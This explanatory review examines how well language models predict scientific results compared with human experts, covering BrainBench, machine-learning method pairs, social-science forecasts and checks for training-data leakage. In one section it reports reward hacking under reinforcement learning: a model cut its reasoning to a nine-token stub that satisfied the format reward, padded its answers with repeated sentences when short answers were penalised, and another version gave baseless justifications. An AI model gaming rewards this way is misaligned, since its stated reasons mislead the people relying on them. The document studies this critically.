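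Mule and colleagues also grouped the pairs by difficulty, measuring the gap between two methods in standard deviations of the scores on their leaderboard. Pairs 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations apart count as hard, those 1.8 to 2.2 apart as medium, and those 2.8 to 3.2 apart as easy. They left out all other pairs, including every pair less than 0.8 apart. If the scores on a leaderboard follow a bell curve, about 43% of all possible pairs are that close. The "hard" questions are therefore not the hardest that a researcher would face, and a model that does well on this test may do worse at choosing between two strong candidates.

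| Model | Hard (494 pairs) | Medium (284) | Easy (91) | All (869) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, not fine-tuned | 18.4% | 26.1% | 11.0% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on winners | 70.9% | 85.6% | 84.6% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain its choice | 64.6% | 79.2% | 83.5% | 71.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on winners | 53.6% | 58.1% | 67.0% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5, highest reasoning setting | 61.9% | 61.3% | 56.0% | 61.1% |

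After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B, a freely available model with about 8 billion weights, scored 77.1% on questions about methods it had not seen in training. This was 16 points higher than the score of GPT-5, a far larger model. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 answered different questions, so its nearly identical score of 77.0% is a coincidence.

The fine-tuned models generally did better when the gap between the methods was larger, but GPT-5 did not. Its drop to 56% on the easy pairs, those with large gaps, could be chance, since there were only 91 of them. Still, a predictor with a good sense of how well methods work should be right more often when the gap is large.

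The comparison with GPT-5 is somewhat uneven. Qwen3 was trained on thousands of pairs from the same kinds of leaderboards, while GPT-5 was given no examples. Qwen3's training also included every pair in both orders, which directly teaches a model to ignore the order. The trained Qwen3 models gave consistent answers on more than 85% of pairs. Mule and colleagues do not report this figure for GPT-5, so its lower score might partly reflect inconsistency.

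Another part of the study suggests that inconsistency explains little of the gap. To collect examples of reasoning, Mule and colleagues asked GPT-5 to compare the methods in 2,125 training pairs, and it chose the winner in 1,369 (64%). If the winner came first in about half of these pairs, and the pairs were about as hard as the test pairs, then 64% estimates GPT-5's ordinary accuracy. That is only 3 points above its score under the both-orders rule, which implies that it changed its choice on about 7% of pairs when the order was reversed. So GPT-5 was probably less accurate than the fine-tuned Qwen3, whose ordinary accuracy must be at least 77%.

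### Whether written reasoning helps

The BrainBench study left open whether models predict better when they reason step by step. In machine learning, the evidence up to GPT-5 suggests reasoning helps only a little. GPT-5's score rose from 57.7% on the lowest reasoning setting to 61.1% on the highest, but Llama 3.1's fell by nearly 3 points when Mule and colleagues told it to reason first. Wen and colleagues found that the reasoning models o1 and o3 did about as well as GPT-4.1 or slightly better. The strongest 2026 models may benefit more, since extra reasoning improved their numerical predictions in a study by Bansal and colleagues.

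Mule and colleagues wanted a model that could explain its choices, so they tried reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the highly rewarded answers more likely. A right choice earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 3. The model could also gain or lose up to 1 point depending on whether it followed a format that included a space for reasoning.

This training raised the model's accuracy to 72.7% but did not produce useful reasoning. After about 24,000 training steps, the answers became very long and then shrank to nine tokens, just enough to satisfy the format and name a winner. Rewards returned to their previous level even though the model had stopped reasoning. When Mule and colleagues added a penalty for short answers, the model padded its answers by repeating three or four sentences.

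They got better explanations by first fine-tuning the model on a small set of examples from papers that explained why one method had beaten another. This fine-tuning brought accuracy to only 37.5%, but reinforcement learning then raised it to 71.4%. The resulting model wrote coherent arguments before choosing. A version trained with a slightly different algorithm reached the same accuracy, but its explanations shrank to brief remarks, such as calling one method "more recent" although the descriptions contained no dates.

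The accuracy of these models has little to do with the quality of their explanations. The most accurate model on this test gives no reasons, and the models with empty or superficial reasoning did as well as the one with coherent arguments. A convincing explanation is therefore a weak reason to trust a particular prediction.

### From one test to another

A model fine-tuned on one collection of pairs may learn patterns that hold only in that collection. To check for this, Mule and colleagues tested their models on a private test set that Wen and colleagues had written from different sources and shared with them. None of the methods in the test set had appeared in the models' training data.

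| Model | Score on Wen and colleagues' pairs |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, not fine-tuned | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on winners | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, best version trained by reinforcement learning | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, not fine-tuned | 12.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on winners | 41.9% |

Qwen3's score of 2.7% before fine-tuning shows how strongly the scoring rule penalizes position bias. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model must have chosen almost entirely by position. If its few consistent choices were right half the time, its ordinary accuracy was still 50%. Fine-tuning on winners raised the score by 61 points but raised ordinary accuracy by at most about 32 points, and perhaps by as little as 13.

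Even so, 67.5% is well above chance, so some of what the model learned from leaderboards carries over to conference papers. Mule and colleagues report a 16-point lead over GPT-4.1 before fine-tuning, which scored 51.4%. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 is the more relevant comparison, and it scored 77.0%, almost 10 points higher than their model. It had the advantages of retrieval and of training pairs from the same pipeline as the test.

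The two scores may not cover exactly the same pairs. Mule and colleagues received 1,750 pairs, 165 more than Wen and colleagues report testing, and neither group explains the difference. If the 1,750 include all of the original 1,585, the Qwen3 model got between 64% and 75% of the original pairs right, depending on how it did on the extra ones, and even at 75% it would trail the fine-tuned GPT-4.1.

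Llama 3.1 has the same number of weights as Qwen3 and received the same training, but it scored more than 20 points lower, so the choice of starting model matters for reasons other than size. Qwen3 is newer, so it may contain more knowledge of recent research, or it may have learned more from the same amount of text.

The models were less accurate outside NLP. Mule and colleagues made 705 more pairs from 46 leaderboards in fields such as speech synthesis and the prediction of molecular properties, using papers from 2024 onwards. The best fine-tuned model scored 49.1%, GPT-5 scored 46.0%, and the version trained only on winners scored 45.7%. These differences could be due to chance, and none of the models clearly beat someone who guesses at random and sticks to each guess. The new pairs also included methods with nearly equal scores, which the main test had left out, so the drop from 77% may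 be due to these harder pairs as well as the unfamiliar fields.

The off-the-shelf models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier. The five 2026 models that Bansal and colleagues tested correctly predicted whether the score would get better or worse for 69% to 82% of ideas without fine-tuning. But those models could see the program and the exact change to the code. Bansal and colleagues had also requested that half of the ideas make the score worse, and an idea's wording might reveal that intent. A direct test would give the same models Wen and colleagues' pairs, with and without fine-tuning, and report their consistency rate alongside their score.

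## Making the comparison with human experts fair

Language models beat human experts by 18 points on BrainBench and by 15.5 points on the 45 machine-learning pairs that experts also answered. How to interpret these leads depends on how the researchers built the expert baseline, and the two studies built theirs very differently. The researchers had to decide who counted as an expert, how much time and pay to offer, whether experts could consult the literature, whether to score single answers or votes, and which questions to use.

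| Choice | BrainBench | Machine-learning pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 171 neuroscientists | 25 NLP researchers, five per topic |
| Questions assigned | At random | By research topic |
| Questions per expert | 9 | 6 to 12 |
| Time per answer | At least 5 seconds | 9.1 minutes on average |
| Pay | None | $50 |
| Outside reading | Forbidden | Not stated |
| Human score | Average of single answers | Majority vote of five |
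| Questions compared | 200 handwritten, 100 by GPT-4 | 45 of 1,585 |

### Who counts as an expert

Luo and colleagues recruited 202 neuroscientists through social media and an email newsletter. They excluded 31 people who failed an attention check, never moved the confidence and expertise sliders, or admitted to cheating. The remaining 171 had worked in neuroscience for ten years on average and included 51 doctoral students, 43 postdoctoral researchers, 43 faculty or academic staff and 18 predoctoral students.

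Each person answered six questions written by people and three written by GPT-4, drawn at random from all of neuroscience. A specialist in memory might therefore have to predict the result of a study on nerve repair. The experts who rated their expertise highest were 66.2% accurate, but that figure is based on about 200 answers, so its margin of error is about 6.5 points either way. The study can't show whether specialists do better than other neuroscientists. Even at the top of that margin, about 73%, the experts who rated themselves highest would still trail the models' average of 81.4%.

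Wen and colleagues matched their experts to the questions by recruiting five researchers for each of five popular NLP topics (long texts, alignment, reasoning, agents and efficient models). About two-thirds had published on their topic, and the others had read widely about it. The researchers had between two and 90 papers, and between 14 and more than 14,000 citations. Each person gave only about nine answers, too few to show whether the senior researchers did better.

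An expert may also know the result already. Luo and colleagues dropped every answer from a participant who recognised the abstract, along with answers that took less than five seconds. The two rules removed only 25 of 1,539 answers. Wen and colleagues dropped three of 225 answers because the expert had read about both methods. Their rule can miss some prior knowledge, since an expert who has read only the paper on the newer method may still have seen its table of results. But such knowledge would raise the human score, so it can't explain why that score was low.

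### Time, pay and reading

The neuroscientists were volunteers whose only reward for careful work was learning at the end which questions they had got right. The NLP researchers spent between 4.5 and 15 minutes on each answer and had to write a reason for it. A researcher who was given nine pairs and paid $50 earned about $37 an hour.

The experts' fee did not depend on their accuracy, unlike the pay of the students who checked the test questions. A bonus for each correct prediction would have been an easy way to encourage more effort.

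Wen and colleagues call their baseline strong partly because five experts together spent more than 45 minutes on each pair. But the experts worked separately, and five people who each think for nine minutes may do worse than one person who studies the pair for 45 minutes or a group that discusses it.

Access to the literature is harder to make fair. Luo and colleagues excluded participants who admitted using outside resources, which makes sense because a quick search could have found the published abstract. The models couldn't search either, but they had already learned from far more papers than anyone could read. BrainBench therefore compares what a model retains from its training with what a neuroscientist remembers.

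In the machine-learning study, the system had the advantage of summaries of related papers and training on 6,000 solved pairs. Wen and colleagues do not say whether their experts could search, and they mention no practice questions. An expert who had seen a hundred solved pairs might have learned, for example, how often the newer method wins. A fairer comparison would give experts the same paper summaries as the system and some solved pairs to practise on. Neither study did this, so neither shows how well people can predict results with good preparation.

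The both-orders rule favoured the experts, who answered each pair only once. The system's score of 64.4% on the 45 pairs could correspond to an ordinary accuracy anywhere from 64.4% to 82.2%.

### Single answers and votes

The neuroscientists' 63.4% is the average accuracy of single answers. A vote is usually more accurate than a single answer if people are right more often than wrong and make different mistakes. If five people each have a probability *p* of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

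10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

If five experts were each right 63.4% of the time and made their errors independently, their majority vote would be right about 74% of the time. A real vote would probably do worse, because some questions mislead most experts. Voting would therefore probably have narrowed the models' lead on BrainBench without closing it. Luo and colleagues have published the individual answers, so other researchers could check this estimate.

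Voting does not help people who are right only half the time. The NLP experts' majority was correct on 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9%. Wen and colleagues do not give the average accuracy of single answers, but they do report that experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time. If that rate was the same whether the majority was right or wrong, single answers were correct about

0.489 × 0.751 + 0.511 × 0.249 = 49%

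of the time. Scoring single answers instead of votes would therefore have made little difference.

The experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare with the 75.8% agreement among reviewers at a major conference. But each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so five people tossing coins would agree with their majority about 69% of the time. The experts agreed somewhat more than that, which suggests they shared some beliefs about what makes a method work, but these beliefs didn't help them pick the better method. Wen and colleagues found that people often wrongly favoured the more mathematically complex method, which may be part of the reason.

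Wen and colleagues also calculated a more generous human score by taking only the best expert on each topic, which gave 27 of 45, or 60.0%. They chose the best experts by their scores on the same 45 pairs, so this result includes luck. If five people guessed at random on nine pairs, the top scorer would get about 69% right on average, so 60.0% is no evidence that even the best experts had any skill at this task. Still, no other choice of one expert per topic could have scored higher than 27, and the system got 29 right.

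### What 45 pairs can show

With only 45 pairs, all of these scores are imprecise. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate a range of plausible values for the true accuracy. If a test-taker gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the 95% interval is

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ), with *z* = 1.96.

| Test-taker | Correct, of 45 | Accuracy | 95% interval |
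|---|---|---|---|
| System | 29 | 64.4% | 50% to 77% |
| Best expert per topic | 27 | 60.0% | 45% to 73% |
| Majority of five experts | 22 | 48.9% | 35% to 63% |

The interval for the best experts is too favourable to them because it doesn't account for how they were selected. Having 222 valid answers does not narrow the majority's interval much, because more experts per pair can't make up for having so few pairs.

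Overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference. The system and the experts answered the same pairs, so a paired test is more suitable. It uses only the pairs that one got right and the other got wrong. If the two were equally good, each would be right on about half of those pairs.

The system was right on seven more pairs than the experts' majority. This could mean that it won seven disagreements and lost none, or that it won 12 and lost five. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven, in either direction, if the two were equally good:

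| System right, experts wrong | Experts right, system wrong | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.07 |
| 12 | 5 | 0.14 |
| 15 | 8 | 0.21 |

Wen and colleagues do not report how often each side was right when the system and the experts disagreed. If the experts' mistakes were unrelated to the system's, the most likely split would be close to 15 for the system and 8 for the experts, which would be weak evidence. The difference would be significant at the usual 5% level only if the experts were right in no more than one disagreement. The 45 pairs alone don't establish that the system predicts better than the experts, though Wen and colleagues write that it beat them "by a large margin".

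A larger study would not be very expensive. If the true lead is 15.5 points and the mistakes are unrelated, about 160 pairs would give an 80% chance of a significant result. At the same pay per pair, the experts would cost about $4,400 instead of $1,250.

On BrainBench, with its 200 handwritten questions, the models' lead is well beyond chance.

### How the 45 pairs were chosen

In their introduction, Wen and colleagues call the 45 pairs a "challenging" subset that they identified, but when they describe the experiment, they mention only sampling 6 to 12 pairs per topic from the test set.

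The difference matters because the system scored 77% on the full test but 64.4% (29 of 45) on these pairs. A system with 77% accuracy would score that low only about 4% of the time. The low score could still be bad luck, but NLP pairs could also be harder than pairs from computer vision or robotics, or Wen and colleagues could have deliberately picked difficult ones.

If the 45 NLP pairs were sampled at random, and NLP pairs are about as hard as the rest, the experts' result on them estimates how they would do on the whole test. The upper end of their interval is 63%, well below the system's 77% on all 1,585 pairs. This comparison would support a real lead for the system, even though the results on the 45 pairs alone do not.

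If Wen and colleagues picked difficult pairs, the experts might score much higher on ordinary ones. The effect would also depend on how the researchers judged difficulty. Choosing pairs that an off-the-shelf model got wrong, for example, could select more cases where the more plausible method lost, and people would tend to get these wrong too. Choosing pairs that their own system got wrong would lower the system's score. Wen and colleagues could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing the selection rule and the answers to each pair.

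### Human forecasts in social science

In social science, models mostly match human forecasters. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 70 US survey experiments, which measured 469 effects and had 119,330 participants. A typical survey experiment shows people different messages and compares their answers to the same questions.

GPT-4 predicted the effects indirectly. The researchers gave it profiles of invented participants, and it predicted how each one would respond under each condition. The profiles included age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook, according to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, an article in the German newspaper taz. The predicted effect was the difference in average predicted response between two conditions.

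The predictions were about as accurate as the average of many people's forecasts. An earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reports a correlation of 0.85 between the model's predictions and the real effects, and describes the model as "equaling or surpassing" human forecasters. The version published in *Nature* in July 2026 claims only similar accuracy.

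Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested 606 effects from 15 megastudies, large experiments that compare many treatments at once. The model's predictions were less accurate there, but comparable to pooled forecasts from experts, so these results were probably harder for anyone to predict. Without the experts' forecasts, the drop in accuracy might have looked like a weakness of language models.

A human baseline also helps to interpret GPT-4's tendency to overestimate effects. Steve Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology, notes that its estimates were about twice the real size. The model may have picked up this error from a literature that tends to report large effects, but taz reports that human forecasters overestimated too, so the error is not unique to language models.

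Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, also found that GPT-4 predicted results about as well as experts. They asked 119 experts, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to predict the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation with the real effects was 0.87 for the experts' combined forecasts, 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. In a second study, participants from a university subject pool made more accurate forecasts when they could consult a chatbot powered by GPT-4.

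A pooled forecast is a much harder standard to beat than a single expert's. Suppose each forecaster's predictions have a correlation of *r* with the real effects, and any two forecasters' predictions have a correlation of *ρ* with each other. If their predictions are equally spread out, the average of *k* forecasters has a correlation with the real effects of

*r* / √( *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*k* ).

Averaging forecasts cancels the errors that are specific to each person, so a large panel can be very accurate even if its members are mediocre. For example, if each forecaster's predictions have a correlation of *r* = 0.4 with the actual results and *ρ* = 0.25 with each other's predictions (both values are invented), the average prediction has a correlation with the results of 0.63 for five forecasters and 0.79 for 119.

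A model that equals a panel of 119 experts may well be better than almost any one of them. The models clearly lead on BrainBench and roughly tie in social science partly because BrainBench compares them with individual experts and the social science work compares them with a panel. A researcher who would otherwise rely on their own judgment needs the comparison with individuals, while a funder who could survey a hundred specialists needs the comparison with a panel.

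### Combining people and models

A laboratory can use both people and models, although a comparison of accuracy treats them as alternatives. Bickley reports that in the social science experiments, combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez and colleagues developed a method for combining the two on BrainBench questions.

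Their method gives each team member a number for each question. Its size is the member's confidence, and its sign is positive for a choice of the first abstract and negative for the second. For a person, the confidence *h* comes from the slider, which runs from 1 to 100. For a model, the confidence *m* is the gap in perplexity. A logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a two-way outcome, turns these numbers into a probability that the first abstract is the original:

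*P* = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −( *b*₀ + *b*₁*h* + *b*₂*m* ) ) ).

The regression estimates the weights *b*₀, *b*₁ and *b*₂ from questions with known answers. A member whose confident answers are usually right gets a large weight, and one who guesses gets a weight close to zero.

Suppose the weights are 0, 0.02 and 4. The model favours the first abstract with a perplexity gap of 0.3, which adds 1.2. A neuroscientist chooses the second abstract with a confidence of 40, which subtracts 0.8. The total is 0.4, so *P* is 60% and the team follows the model. If the neuroscientist's confidence were 80, the total would be −0.4, *P* would be 40%, and the team would follow the neuroscientist.

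Yáñez and colleagues applied this method to the 503 human answers to the 100 GPT-4 questions. They formed every possible team from one person and three Llama 2 chat models, and tested each team on questions they had not used to fit the weights. Adding a person improved every team of models. When they gave all answers equal confidence, adding a person no longer helped reliably.

The human answers show why confidence matters so much:

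| Confidence on the slider | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Low (up to 33) | 174 | 63.2% |
| Moderate (34 to 66) | 185 | 66.5% |
| High (above 66) | 144 | 81.9% |

Together these answers were about 70% correct. The models scored 8 to 13 points higher on these questions, which puts their average at roughly 78% to 83%, so the experts' most confident answers were about as accurate as a typical model's. This may be partly because experts were confident on easy questions, which the models would also tend to get right. Even so, an expert baseline that averages all answers hides that experts often know when they are likely to be right.

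The experiment by Yáñez and colleagues is useful evidence that a less accurate partner can improve a prediction, although its design made a benefit easier to find. They used the GPT-4 questions, where the gap between models and people was smaller, and deliberately chose models that were not the best on BrainBench. The first version of the paper describes the models' lead on these questions as a small margin. The reported significance is also somewhat overstated, because the test treats teams as independent observations even though they share the same human answers and three models.

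The benefit could shrink as models improve, or grow if teams include several people. The method works with any number of members, but Yáñez and colleagues never put more than one person in a team. A team of one model and five neuroscientists would be a natural next test, and the published data would be enough to run it on many of the questions.

Nobody can run the same analysis on the machine-learning pairs, because Wen and colleagues asked their experts for a choice and a reason but not a confidence rating. A future study could easily add that question. If NLP researchers are also accurate when they feel sure, their judgment would be worth combining with a model's, even if their average accuracy is close to 50%.

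## Checking whether the model had already seen the answer

The comparisons between models and experts are valid only if neither already knew the results. Luo and colleagues let neuroscientists report when they recognised an abstract, and excluded those answers. Language models can't reliably report what they have read, so researchers need other ways to check whether the results were in the training data.

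Leakage would have to be extensive to explain the models' whole lead on BrainBench. Suppose that without it the models would have matched the experts' 63.4%, and that they got every leaked question right. To reach their actual average of 81.4%, they would have needed leaks on

(81.4 − 63.4) / (100 − 63.4) = 49%

of the questions. If only 10% of the answers leaked, the models' average would be about 2 points too high.

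An answer can reach a model by several routes, and each has its own check:

| Route | Check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The training data include the paper | Look for signs that the model memorised the text | A single reading that leaves no visible trace |
| A preprint or talk revealed the result earlier | Date each paper by its first public version, or compare older and newer papers | Talks and drafts that nobody can date |
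| Later papers cite the result | Train a model only on older text | Leakage into other, larger models |
| A search returns the answer | Restrict the search by date | Wrong dates, revised documents, and rankings shaped by later events |
| The stated cut-off is too early | Use only questions newer than the model's release | Facts that the developer adds after release |

### Signs of memorised text

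Luo and colleagues tested for memorisation by comparing two measures of the same text:

ratio = compressed size / perplexity.

The compressed size comes from zlib, a common file-compression program that shortens a text partly by replacing repeated strings of characters. That size does not depend on the language model's training data. A text that is hard to compress should normally be hard for a model to predict too, so if the model's perplexity is low anyway, the text was probably in its training data. In an invented example, an abstract that compresses to 800 bytes and has a perplexity of 8 has a ratio of 100. A passage with the same compressed size and a perplexity of 2 has a ratio of 400, which suggests memorisation.

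For comparison, Luo and colleagues used the Gettysburg Address, Abraham Lincoln's 1863 speech, which probably appears many times in the models' training data. They expected its old-fashioned English to compress poorly. They checked the three largest models, which have the most capacity to memorise, and found signs of memorisation for the speech but not for the BrainBench abstracts.

Luo and colleagues also calculated the ratio for texts they knew were inside or outside a model's training data. Galactica's training data include preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from the second half of 2021 but none from the second half of 2023. The ratios of the two groups overlapped heavily, so an ordinary ratio is about equally likely whether or not the model has read a paper. It therefore can't show that the BrainBench abstracts were new to the models, only that the models had not memorised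 them in the way they had memorised the Gettysburg Address.

Luo and colleagues suggest that models store papers they have read once as general patterns, not word for word. That may be true, but even a small effect from having read a paper could matter on BrainBench, because the score depends only on which version has the lower perplexity. Suppose that reading a 300-token abstract once makes its true finding eight times more probable. The perplexity falls from 8 to about 7.94 and the ratio rises from 100 to 100.7. That change would be too small to detect among the normal differences between abstracts, yet it could reverse the model's choice.

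A more informative test would measure how much training on a paper improves a model's accuracy. Researchers could write altered versions of the 2021 preprints that Galactica was trained on and of the 2023 preprints that it was not, then compare its accuracy on the two sets. If the accuracy were the same, undetected leakage would hardly matter.

### Preprints and talks

A model can also learn a result from a preprint before the journal publishes it. Luo and colleagues reasoned that papers from early 2023 were more likely than later ones to have a preprint in the training data. If preprints helped, the early abstracts should have been easier for the models. But there was almost no correlation between publication date and the perplexity gap (between −0.03 and 0.03 for Falcon-180B, Llama-2-70B and Galactica-120B).

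With 200 abstracts, a true correlation of about −0.15 could still produce such results. The comparison also can detect leakage only if the amount of leakage changed over the year. A preprint can appear a year or more before the journal version, so similar shares of the January and October papers may have had preprints before the cut-off. The correlation would then be close to zero however much the preprints helped.

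A more conclusive check would be to find out which of the 200 abstracts had a preprint before a model's cut-off, then compare the model's accuracy on abstracts with and without one. Conference websites may also have published short summaries of talks and posters that include the findings, but these are harder to trace than preprints because no archive lists all talks and posters.

Machine learning researchers often post a paper online months before presenting it at a conference. Wen and colleagues apply their cut-off of 1 June 2024 to only one method in each test pair. The other can be much older, which is reasonable because new methods are compared with existing ones. In their NeurIPS abstract, however, Wen and colleagues make the stronger claim that the pairs themselves were published after the cut-off.

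The rule works only if "published" means first made public, and Wen and colleagues do not say how they dated papers with earlier preprints. For example, a paper posted as a preprint in February 2024 and presented in August would be newer than the cut-off by its conference date, but GPT-4.1's training data could have included the preprint, along with the table that shows which method won.

Fine-tuning could make this problem worse. The 6,000 training pairs are older than the cut-off, so GPT-4.1's pretraining data probably included many of the papers behind them. Fine-tuning it to name the winners may have trained it to recall results as well as predict them, and recall would help on any test pair with an early preprint. This could also help explain why GPT-3.5 gained so much less from the same fine-tuning, since its pretraining data ends too early to include many of these papers.

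But recall would have to be common to explain the fine-tuned model's full score. If GPT-4.1 guessed whenever it didn't recall the winner, and got 50% of those pairs right, the most that guessing can achieve on average, it would have needed to recall the winner in 54% of the test pairs to reach 77%. Wen and colleagues could test this by reporting accuracy separately for pairs whose newer method first appeared online after the cut-off.

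### A model that could not have read the answers

Later papers can reveal a result even if the model was never trained on the original paper. For example, a 2024 review might mention in half a sentence that damage to some brain region impaired memory, and searching the training data for the original abstract would not find that mention. The surest protection is to control everything the model is trained on.

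Luo, Sun and Love (2024), in *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, trained GPT-2 from random weights using only the pre-2023 neuroscience papers that were also used to train BrainGPT. This collection is less than a thousandth the size of Llama 2's training data. According to the BrainBench paper, it contained no preprints and none of the test abstracts.

The smallest model roughly matched the experts, and the largest beat them, 72% to 63.4%. That lead of nearly 9 points is more than twice the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The BrainBench paper calls the from-scratch result superhuman, which is true only of the larger versions.

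The smallest model reached 63% only after Luo, Sun and Love also retrained the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A model trained from scratch with GPT-2's original tokenizer was less accurate. The original tokenizer often breaks the names of brain regions and neurotransmitters into fragments, while the new one keeps more of them whole. About 25% of the new tokenizer's vocabulary is associated with neuroscience, compared with 12% of the original's.

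The researchers also fine-tuned the released version of GPT-2 on the same papers, and it scored 63.5%. That version dates from 2019, so its original training data can't have contained the 2023 results either.

These experiments are the best evidence that BrainBench measures prediction. A model with no access to the results can outperform the experts, although its lead is only about half the larger models' 18 points. Size could explain much of the remaining difference, since accuracy rose by 9 points between the smallest and largest GPT-2 models trained on the same data. Leakage could also explain some of it, because ruling it out for GPT-2 does not rule it out for Llama 2 or Mistral.

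Even this training set may contain strong hints, such as a 2022 paper reporting a closely related finding. But an expert could have read that paper too, so a model that uses it is still predicting.

### Searching only older papers

A model whose training data doesn't contain the answer can still find it through retrieval, and the usual remedy is to accept only documents from before a certain date. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) show in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* how this can fail on the open web. They searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to pages dated January to September of that year. One result was dated 14 January but mentioned the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

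Websites often update a page without changing its date, or show recent headlines beside an old article. A search engine may also have the date wrong.

The order of search results can give away information even if every document predates the outcome being predicted. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, the top results were about US politics. The date had no strong political meaning until the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, but the search engine had since learned the association. Similarly, an engine trained on recent papers might rank older work on a technique higher if the technique later became successful.

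Wen and colleagues searched only the preprint server arXiv, which records when authors submit each paper. Its dates are much more reliable than those of ordinary web pages, but filtering by date still leaves some gaps:

- If Wen and colleagues dated test papers by conference, the search could return an earlier preprint of the very paper that reports the result.
- Authors can revise a preprint after the cut-off and add newer comparisons. Wen and colleagues downloaded full papers but do not say which version they used.
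- The search engine, Exa, uses a neural network to match the meaning of a query, so later research may have influenced its rankings.

Their results can't rule out the first two problems. Retrieval raised GPT-4.1's score only when it supplied summaries of whole papers. Leaked results tables would produce the same pattern, because they appear only in the full paper. If the search had revealed the winner in 19% of the pairs, that alone would account for the 11-point gain.

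A researcher could check whether this happened by searching the retrieved papers for any that compare both methods in a pair, then remove those papers and run the test again.

Removing suspicious documents can introduce its own bias. Paleka and colleagues describe an article that pointed to the wrong outcome until its publisher corrected it. A filter that discards the corrected article also removes the misleading evidence a forecaster would have seen at the time, which makes the question too easy. They suggest saving dated copies of documents. They also suggest using an older search model or a simple keyword method to keep later events from affecting the rankings, although either may find less useful material.

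### How far to trust a cut-off date

All these date rules depend on knowing when a model's training data ends. Developers publish cut-off dates to tell users when answers may become unreliable, but they do not guarantee that the model has seen nothing newer. The date may cover only the main body of training text and not later training on users' preferences, which can add more recent information.

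Paleka and colleagues give an example from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, whose stated cut-off was October 2023. They asked when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, and the model answered that there was no public record of a meeting. After they added an instruction giving its cut-off as November 2023, it answered that the two had met in San Francisco on 15 November, a date that became public only on 8 November. The answer may have been a lucky guess, because in October the press had discussed a possible November meeting. But the example shows that a model's denial is poor evidence that it lacks the information.

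The model's release date is a safer limit, since the weights of a released version rarely change. However, the developer can still give the model newer information by updating its system prompt, a set of standing instructions. Paleka and colleagues cite a reported prompt for Anthropic's Claude that mentioned the January 2025 inauguration, although the model's cut-off was November 2024.

Applied to BrainBench, the release-date rule separates the model families quite clearly:

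| Model family | Stated cut-off | First release | 2023 papers that must be new to the first models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica | July 2022 | November 2022 | All |
| Falcon | December 2022 | May 2023 | Those after May |
| Llama 2 | September 2022 | July 2023 | Those after July |
| Mistral | Unknown | September 2023 | Those after September |

Galactica came out before 2023, so its training data can't include the journal issues that contain the test papers, or any later work that cites them. The results could have leaked into that data only through an early preprint or talk. Every Galactica model still beat the experts. Together with the GPT-2 experiments, this makes it very unlikely that leakage explains the models' whole lead over the experts.

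The machine-learning test has no comparable model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, more than ten months after its stated cut-off, and few of the test papers could be newer than the release. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cut-off as a compromise. Wen and colleagues started their test period immediately after the cut-off, but they could drop the pairs from summer 2024 and see whether accuracy falls.

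The researchers did respect the stated cut-off dates of other models. They explain in a footnote that they left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because its cut-off was November 2024, but their introduction lists it among the models that did no better than guessing.

### Splitting a test by date

Mule and colleagues grouped the methods on each leaderboard in their main data by year, then put about 80% of each group in the training set and the rest in the test set. No method appears in both sets, but because they did not split the data at a cut-off date, the test set includes many old papers that GPT-5 has probably read, along with later papers that discuss them.

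GPT-5's 61.1% may therefore reflect recall as well as prediction, and its score on truly new methods could be lower. Its modest result also suggests that having read a paper does not guarantee recall, at least when the question leaves out the method's name, year and results. The fine-tuned Qwen3 model's 77.1% has the same problem, because the model may have read many of the same papers and fine-tuning could have helped it recall them.

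Mixing the years creates another kind of leakage. Some training pairs are newer than some test pairs, so later results can leak into the model's predictions. For example, training pairs from 2022 might show one type of neural network repeatedly outperforming others, which would help the model choose between two methods from 2019. A researcher in 2019 did not have that evidence. Paleka and colleagues describe the same problem in political forecasting, where a model trained on the winner of an election has an unfair advantage on a question about the earlier primaries.

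Mule and colleagues used papers from 2024 onwards for their 705 non-NLP pairs, partly because of the models' training cut-off dates. Every model scored much lower on these pairs, with drops of 31 points for the Qwen3 model fine-tuned on winners, 25 for the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and 15 for GPT-5.

Models may have scored higher on the earlier set because they remembered the answers, but the unfamiliar fields and closer pairs could also explain the drops. Some models may also have seen the new set in training. Papers with Code closed in July 2025, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, so every pair predates that release. Llama 3.1 is the least likely to have seen the answers, since Meta gives its training cut-off as December 2023. It scored 31.2%, little more than the 25% expected from random guessing.

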